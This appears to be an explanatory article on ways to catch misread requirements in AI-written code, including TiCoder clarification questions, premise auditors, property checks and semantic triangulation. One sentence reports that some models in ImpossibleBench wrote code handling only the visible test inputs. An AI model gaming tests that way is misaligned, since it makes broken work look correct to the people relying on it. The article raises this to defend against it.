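Suppose a model writes ten pricing programs, six with `> 50` and four with `>= 50`. Six pass a test that expects $100 for 50 items and four fail, so the test scores 0.67. All ten pass a test that expects $20 for 10 items, so that test scores 0. TiCoder therefore presents the 50-item test to the shop, and when the shop says $100 is wrong, it discards the six programs that return it. The disagreement among the programs reveals the ambiguity in the request, so the model doesn't have to detect it beforehand.

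The method fails if all ten programs contain `> 50`. The test at 50 items then scores 0, like the one at 10, so TiCoder has no basis for asking about it. Voting among programs has the same weakness. TiCoder works against misreadings that a model makes only some of the time. A different model could help by adding programs with the other reading.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried TiCoder with 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, choosing a correct program from up to five suggestions or saying that none was correct. On one task they saw all the suggestions at once. On another they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and on the remaining one they supplied the expected outputs for two inputs.

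| Measure | Saw all suggestions | Judged two tests | Supplied two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging tests produced significantly more correct answers than seeing all the suggestions, and both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the reported load. Differences in time were not significant. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each condition had only 15 answers. The researchers had also chosen tests that would eliminate one or two wrong suggestions, which real tests might not do.

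Participants also made mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrongly wrote 3. This suggests people find it easier to check an answer than to produce one, though they might also have accepted a plausible wrong answer. When a user misjudges a test, TiCoder removes every correct program from its list of programs, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions they aren't sure about.

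Experiments with simulated users show how well TiCoder could work if nobody made such mistakes, because a program answered each question by consulting the correct solution. Across four models and two benchmarks, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct programs by an average of about 46 percentage points. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier version needed an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other to find a test that matched the user's intent. These numbers are low, but the benchmarks consist of short, self-contained functions.

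In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), a user asks for the elements that two lists share, and TiCoder proposes a test in which the result contains a duplicate. The user rejects it, and that one answer makes clear that each element should appear only once. Researchers still need to find out how many such questions are worth asking. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing targeted questions with user approval of every test, to see how many wrong expected outputs remain for a given number of interruptions.

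Agreed examples also help against motivated bias, because the requester can insist on an input the author would rather avoid. They work best as held-out tests, because a model that can see them may write code that handles only those inputs, as some models did in ImpossibleBench.

### Changing the evidence without asking anyone

When nobody can answer questions, a system has to find evidence that doesn't depend on the original misreading. He and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in their experiment with false premises. For Qwen 7B on HumanEval+, where the false premise was that every list was sorted, the results were:

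| Change | Tasks with a correct program chosen | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.03% | – |
| More tests written under the false premise | 78.00% | +0.97 |
| More programs written under the false premise | 76.67% | −0.36 |
| New programs written without the premise, same tests | 77.70% | +0.67 |
| Preference for the new programs when test scores were close | 81.08% | +4.05 |
| Auditor that looked for unjustified assumptions | 81.76% | +4.73 |
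| Several audits from different angles | 82.43% | +5.40 |

More work under the same false premise barely helped. Writing new programs without the premise produced some correct ones, but the system rarely chose them when it used the old tests. The improvement came from changing how the system chose among the programs. In one method, an auditor, GPT-4o-mini, read each program and rated how much it relied on assumptions that the task didn't justify. Simply preferring the new programs, with no auditor, did nearly as well.

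In a separate comparison, an auditor whose instructions still contained the false premise gained 3.38 points, compared with 4.05 for an auditor whose instructions didn't. Telling a model to look for unjustified assumptions therefore helped even when it had read the false premise. This is encouraging for real misreadings, where there is no planted sentence to delete.

But the auditor had a substantial hint. It was instructed not to target a particular premise "such as sortedness", but was then given a list of assumptions to look for that included ordering. The prompt for writing new programs also included a warning against assuming sorted inputs. Someone who doesn't know what a model has misread can't write such a specific warning. On LiveCodeBench, the false premise was about input size, which wasn't on the auditor's list, and the best alternative methods gained only 0 to 1.36 points.

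The gains are also small in absolute terms. The percentages imply about 150 tasks, so a gain of 5.40 points means eight more tasks solved. He and colleagues applied the alternative methods only to tasks that a statistical model flagged as risky. That model was trained on tasks with known answers, and a new project might not have enough of them.

### Properties that any correct program must satisfy

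A general property is a statement that should hold for every input, such as "sorting a list never changes its length". A computer can then check it on thousands of inputs, so the choice of inputs isn't left to an author who avoids awkward ones. The check also doesn't need an expected output for each input, so the author can't copy those outputs from the code.

For the pricing program, one correct property is that the price per item never rises as the order grows. The faulty program also satisfies this property, because starting the discount at 51 items instead of 50 doesn't make the price per item rise at any point. Testing a property reveals a misreading only if the resulting code violates that property.

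It's also easy to write a property that correct code violates. Under the shop's rule, 49 items cost $98 and 50 items cost $90, so a tester who insisted on the plausible property "a larger order never costs less" would reject the correct program.

Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* that a model can repeat its coding mistake when it writes a general property to check the code. One task required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. A program always chose equal numbers, and a property written separately by a model contained the same wrong calculation, so the program passed.

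They instead have a model write programs for both the original problem and its inverse, which needs a different algorithm, and keep the programs whose answers are consistent. For example, the inverse of finding an order's price is finding the orders with a given price. A simple version for the discount is to ask the model for the smallest order that gets 10% off. If the model answers 50 and the program starts the discount at 51, one of them is wrong.

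This works if the model makes different mistakes on the two problems. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time and made the same mistake 23% of the time, so a vote among its programs would choose the mistake. If it also solved the reversed problem correctly 7% of the time but made the matching mistake only 1% of the time, a random pair of programs, one for each problem, would agree on the correct answer with probability 0.49% (0.07 × 0.07) and on the mistake with probability 0.23% (0.23 × 0.01). About two thirds of these agreements would be correct. If the matching mistake were also 23% likely, fewer than one in ten agreements would be correct.

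Across three models, Dai and colleagues found that programs showing this kind of agreement were 16% more likely to be correct than programs that passed model-written tests or other automatic checks. But many problems are hard to reverse, and the method requires several programs for each version of the problem. It may also fail when the model misreads wording that appears in both versions. For example, a model that always takes "50 or more" to mean "more than 50" will give 51 as the smallest discounted order.

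### What to try first

Someone who doesn't know which cause is at work should usually check the expected outputs before pushing for more inputs. With the numbers used above, clarifying the requirement catches more faults than paying for them whenever the chance that the author has misread it is above about 41%. More inputs can also do harm while the author's reading is wrong, because they add tests that enforce the mistake. A sensible order is:

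1. Open a fresh context and have the model write tests from the requirement, without the code. This is cheap and prevents copying. If a new test fails, treat the conflict as a question about the requirement, since self-written tests often reject correct programs.
2. List inputs on which different readings would give different results. Boundaries such as 50 items are good candidates, as are inputs on which several programs disagree and inputs that would catch surviving mutants.
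3. Ask the person who made the request about a few of these inputs, and allow "I don't know" as an answer. Keep the agreed examples as held-out tests.
4. Compare the answers with the original tests. If the tests had the right inputs and the wrong outputs, correct the wording of the requirement and write the tests again, still without showing the code.
5. If the tests left out the revealing inputs, reward confirmed faults or give the testing to someone with no stake in a pass. Run the new tests on a program known to be correct, if there is one, and count the false alarms.
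6. Use a different model and general properties to look for inputs that nobody has asked about. When they disagree with the program, go back to the requester before changing the code.

If the requester can't be reached, the different model and the reversed problem move up to third place. Agreement between them is then the best evidence available, but the delivered program should come with a note of any point in the requirement that nobody could confirm, such as whether an order of exactly 50 items gets the discount.
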